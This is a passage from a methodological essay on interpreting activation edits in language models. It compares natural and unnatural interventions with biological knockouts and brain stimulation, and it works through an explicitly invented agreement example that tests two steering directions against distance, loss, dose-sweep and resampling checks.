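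The case for natural states rests instead on which effect the researcher wants to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a causal effect as a difference between two settings of $X$ in background circumstances $B$:

$$Y_{\mathrm{do}(x),\,B} - Y_{\mathrm{do}(x'),\,B}$$

In the earlier invented dose sweep, the number coordinate affects the verb through the natural route when its value is between −1 and 1, and through the hidden neuron when its value is above 2. Both are real effects of the same coordinate, but only the first comes from changing it between values that occur in sentences. It is a mistake to measure the second effect and report it as the first.

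An edit can also fail Woodward's second condition by affecting the outcome through something other than the variable it targets. For example, giving patients a drug can help them through a placebo effect even if the drug itself does nothing. Similarly, the gender edit in the parasite-feature example also changes grammatical number, which the verb depends on, so it is not a valid intervention on gender, however natural the resulting state is. In the hidden-neuron example, the neuron reads the number coordinate itself, so that edit can meet all four conditions and still use an unnatural value.

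### Knockouts, lesions and stimulation

Biologists learn a lot from unnatural interventions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one group of genes produces a trait, and a backup group becomes active only if the first is inactivated. Knocking out the first group alone leaves the trait intact. A geneticist can reveal the first group's role by holding the backup group inactive and then switching the first group on and off.

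An organism with both groups inactive may never occur naturally, but the experiment is still informative about normal organisms because it uses the unnatural one only as a comparison for the normal one, in which the first group is active and the backup is inactive. The comparison would mislead if inactivating both groups also made the organism ill and the illness removed the trait. An ablation can mislead in the same way when its replacement value does damage of its own.

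Some causal claims can be tested only with combinations of values that natural inputs never produce. In the cancelling-weights network, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are always equal on natural inputs, so showing that $h_2$ directly affects the output requires changing it while holding $h_1$ fixed. Joshi and colleagues similarly point out that testing whether sentiment and topic vary independently requires a case in which one changes and the other doesn't. If no text provides such a case, researchers have to create it by editing the model's internal state. The result shows what the network would do with the new combination, but not that the combination plays any part in its ordinary behaviour.

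Neuroscientists face the same problem when they stimulate or silence parts of the brain. In *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction*, Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990) applied small currents to a motion-sensitive brain area in monkeys. The monkeys' judgements of moving dots shifted towards the direction that the stimulated neurons respond to most strongly. An electrical current activates neurons artificially, but general disruption would not explain a shift in that particular direction.

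Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), found that temporarily silencing motor cortex in rats, or a song-related area in songbirds, severely disrupted learned skills, but that these skills recovered without retraining after permanent lesions to the same areas. In the birds, the sudden silencing disturbed a second song area that receives input from the first, and after a lesion this disturbance disappeared within days. Losing a skill when an area is silenced therefore does not prove that the area is essential for it. Jazayeri and Afraz (2017), in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, offer a geometric framework for interpreting both perturbations that match the brain's intrinsic activity patterns and those that do not.

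These studies support using unnatural edits as evidence, but they justify leaving out natural comparisons less well in language models than in neuroscience. A researcher with access to a model's activations can copy a natural state exactly and rerun the same input as often as needed, while an electrode cannot reproduce the exact activity of a whole brain area from another occasion.

### Testing whether a direction is inert

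Testing whether a direction is inert requires moving the activation along it. Grant and colleagues accept that a researcher may want to edit the behavioural null-space to test that it is null. If activations on natural inputs never vary along that direction, every such edit is unnatural.

Calling a direction "inert" can mean that it explains none of the differences between the model's natural outputs. If natural activations never vary along the direction, this is true without any experiment. "Inert" can also mean that no change along the direction would alter the output, which only an edit can test. If a large edit alters the output, the direction is not inert in the second sense but may still be inert in the first. If the output doesn't change, the result covers only the edit sizes and contexts tested.

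### What each kind of claim needs

An edit that changes a model's answer shows only that later computation responds to the edit. Claiming that the edit changed a particular variable also requires evidence that the model's next operation uses the new value, as in the register tests in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* A claim about the model's natural mechanism requires further evidence, because a model may be able to use a value that it doesn't normally rely on.

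| Claim | What it needs | Checks that bear on it | Result that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control: this edit changes the output | An effect at the stated strength in the stated contexts; no natural state | New contexts; loss on unrelated text; other directions of equal length, if the claim is about this direction | The effect disappears in a context that the claim covers |
| Localisation: this site carries the information | A value that is natural at the site, from a source run that differs only in this information | Distance; patches in both directions; patches at several sites together | A source run with the same information as the base run has the same effect |
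| Variable: this subspace encodes the property | An edit that changes the property without changing anything else that affects the output | Matched natural states; swaps of a larger subspace; attempts to fit false relations; a different next operation | The same method fits false relations equally well, or later steps do not use the new value |
| Natural mechanism: the unedited model computes the answer this way | Evidence for the variable at natural values, and evidence that unedited runs depend on it | Dose sweep within the natural range; activity of later neurons; resampling the subspace on ordinary inputs | The effect depends on neurons that natural states do not activate, or resampling changes nothing and no other component compensates |

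Only control claims can do without natural states entirely. For the other three, an unnatural state weakens the evidence but doesn't refute the claim, since later layers may ignore the unnatural part. The researcher then has to test that part separately.

### A worked check on two invented edits

This example and its results are invented. A researcher is studying how a language model chooses between "is" and "are" after "The author near the senators". She has two perpendicular directions in the layer 13 activations at the last token. Direction A comes from DAS, and direction B comes from a search for steering vectors that favour "are".

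Plural sentences exceed matched singular ones by an average of 2 along A and 0.5 along B. The standard deviation among plural sentences is 0.5 along each. Edit A adds 2, the natural difference along A. Edit B has to add 4, which is eight times the natural difference along B.

#### Fixing the claim and the limits

Before testing either edit, the researcher writes down the claim that, in sentences of this form, the unedited model stores the subject's number along the direction and uses it to choose the verb. This is a natural-mechanism claim. She will judge the three other kinds of claim separately.

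She uses 1,000 plural sentences to estimate the mean and covariance of the activations along their first 50 principal components, which include both directions. She uses another 400 plural sentences to set the limits and applies the edits to 200 singular sentences. None of these sentences were used to find the directions.

Each limit covers 95 per cent of the natural comparisons. For distance and entropy, the comparisons are the 400 held-out plural sentences. For loss and KL divergence, she copies the layer-13 activation between plural sentences that differ only in the subject noun and records how much the output changes. If the edited states behaved like natural ones, about 190 of the 200 would fall within each limit. She requires at least 180, or 90 per cent, to allow for sampling error.

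#### Distance, loss, entropy and matched output

| Measure | Limits from natural plural states | Edit A within limits | Edit B within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 5.8 to 8.7 | 94% | 4% |
| Entropy of the next token | 0.7 to 1.6 nats | 95% | 92% |
| Rise in loss on the four words after the verb | At most 0.08 nats per word | 93% | 38% |
| KL from the matched plural sentence's output | At most 0.10 nats | 92% | 21% |

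Edit A passes all four checks. Edit B passes only the entropy check, which shows that the model's output probabilities are about as concentrated as usual, though they may be concentrated on the wrong words. Edit B also moves the average state 3.5 units (seven standard deviations) past the plural mean, which raises the typical distance from about 7 to about 10.

#### Dose sweep and controls of equal length

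The next table gives the average logit of "are" minus that of "is". Natural plural sentences average 2.9.

| Dose | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction A | −2.6 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Direction B | −2.6 | −2.6 | −2.5 | −2.4 | −0.9 | 2.9 |

At its natural dose, direction B closes only 2 per cent of the gap between singular and plural sentences, even though edit B scores slightly higher than edit A on the normalised patching measure (1.00 against 0.98).

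For each edit, the researcher tests 20 random-difference directions of the same length. The largest shift from these directions is 0.6 at length 2 and 1.3 at length 4, far below the edits' shifts of 5.4 and 5.5. Length alone therefore doesn't explain either effect, though a hidden pathway still could.

#### New contexts and later neurons

A vector that only promotes the word "are" should fail when the sentence needs a different plural verb. The researcher therefore begins each sentence with "Last year", so that the correct verb is "was" or "were". Edit A makes "were" the most probable verb in 92 per cent of sentences, compared with 97 per cent for natural plural sentences. Edit B produces "were" in only 9 per cent and "are" in 83 per cent.

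She then looks for later neurons that exceed their highest value on natural plural sentences. After edit B, two neurons in layer 17 exceed theirs in almost every run. Capping each one at its own highest natural value lowers the average logit difference from 2.9 to −1.8, which removes 85 per cent of the edit's effect. The same procedure hardly changes the result for edit A.

The last test uses unedited sentences, half singular and half plural. The researcher replaces the component along each direction with its value from a random sentence. About half of these values will come from a sentence with the wrong grammatical number, so accuracy should fall to about 50 per cent if the model relies entirely on that component. Accuracy falls from 98 to 53 per cent for direction A, but only to 97 per cent for direction B.

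#### When the checks disagree

Edit A fails only in sentences such as "The author that the senators admire", where the model produces "are" 58 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for natural plural versions. The edited states still pass the distance and entropy checks, even with limits set from plural sentences of this type.

These results are compatible because the distance check covers only the last token, and later layers may still use the singular noun at position 2. To test this, the researcher also makes the subject noun's activation plural at layer 13, and the share of "are" rises to 94 per cent. The last token therefore doesn't carry all the relevant information in these sentences. If the second edit had made no difference, she would have had to leave the disagreement unresolved.

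| Claim | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Supported, but unreliable in relative clauses | Supported for "are" at eight times the natural difference, with damage to later words |
| Localisation at the last token | Supported for the original sentence form; incomplete in relative clauses | No useful evidence, because the inserted value is unnatural |
| Variable | Supported, because the verb also fits the tense | Rejected, because the edit promotes "are" where "were" is needed |
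| Natural mechanism | Supported for the original sentence form | Rejected, because the effect depends mostly on abnormal neuron activity and resampling barely matters |

Distance alone would not have justified the verdict on edit B's mechanism, which rests on the neuron and resampling tests.

### What a paper should report

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose that researchers state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and, if so, name the strategy that supports it. In the main text, researchers would list their assumptions and the evidence for them, give a test or possible counter-evidence for each core assumption, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

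One assumption listed for activation patching is pathway exclusivity, which means that the patch does not activate dormant parallel circuits. The neuron and capping tests in the example check this assumption directly.

Lin and Liu's evidence that papers omit such assumptions is less complete than their totals suggest. The coders in the 30-paper audit read only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, so they could not have found a section on assumptions in the main text. The smaller audit covered main texts, but it used one coder and ten hand-picked papers. Lin and Liu's proposal doesn't depend on how common the omission is, though. They acknowledge that such sections could become a formality.

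Numbers make a purely formal statement harder. For an activation edit, a reader needs:

- the exact claim, which of the four kinds it is, and the sentences it covers;
- the model, layer, position and formula for the edit, with its length in units of the natural difference;
- the natural states used for comparison, how many there were, and which were held out to set the limits;
- the result of every check for each edited run, including any that failed;
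- the full dose sweep, and the number, type and results of the control directions;
- the contexts tested, and the alternative explanations that the results do not rule out.

The first two items correspond to Joshi and colleagues' estimand (the quantity that would answer the question) and intervention class (the set of edits the answer applies to). For edit A, the estimand could be the average change in the verb's logit difference when the component along direction A is set to its plural value. That change alone would not measure how much the unedited model depends on the component, so the resampling result needs its own entry.

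Readers can also use the results for individual runs to apply their own standards. With a pass mark of 95 per cent instead of 90, edit A would fail three of the four checks in the first results table. But natural states would also fall below 95 per cent about half the time, because each limit is set to exclude 5 per cent of them.
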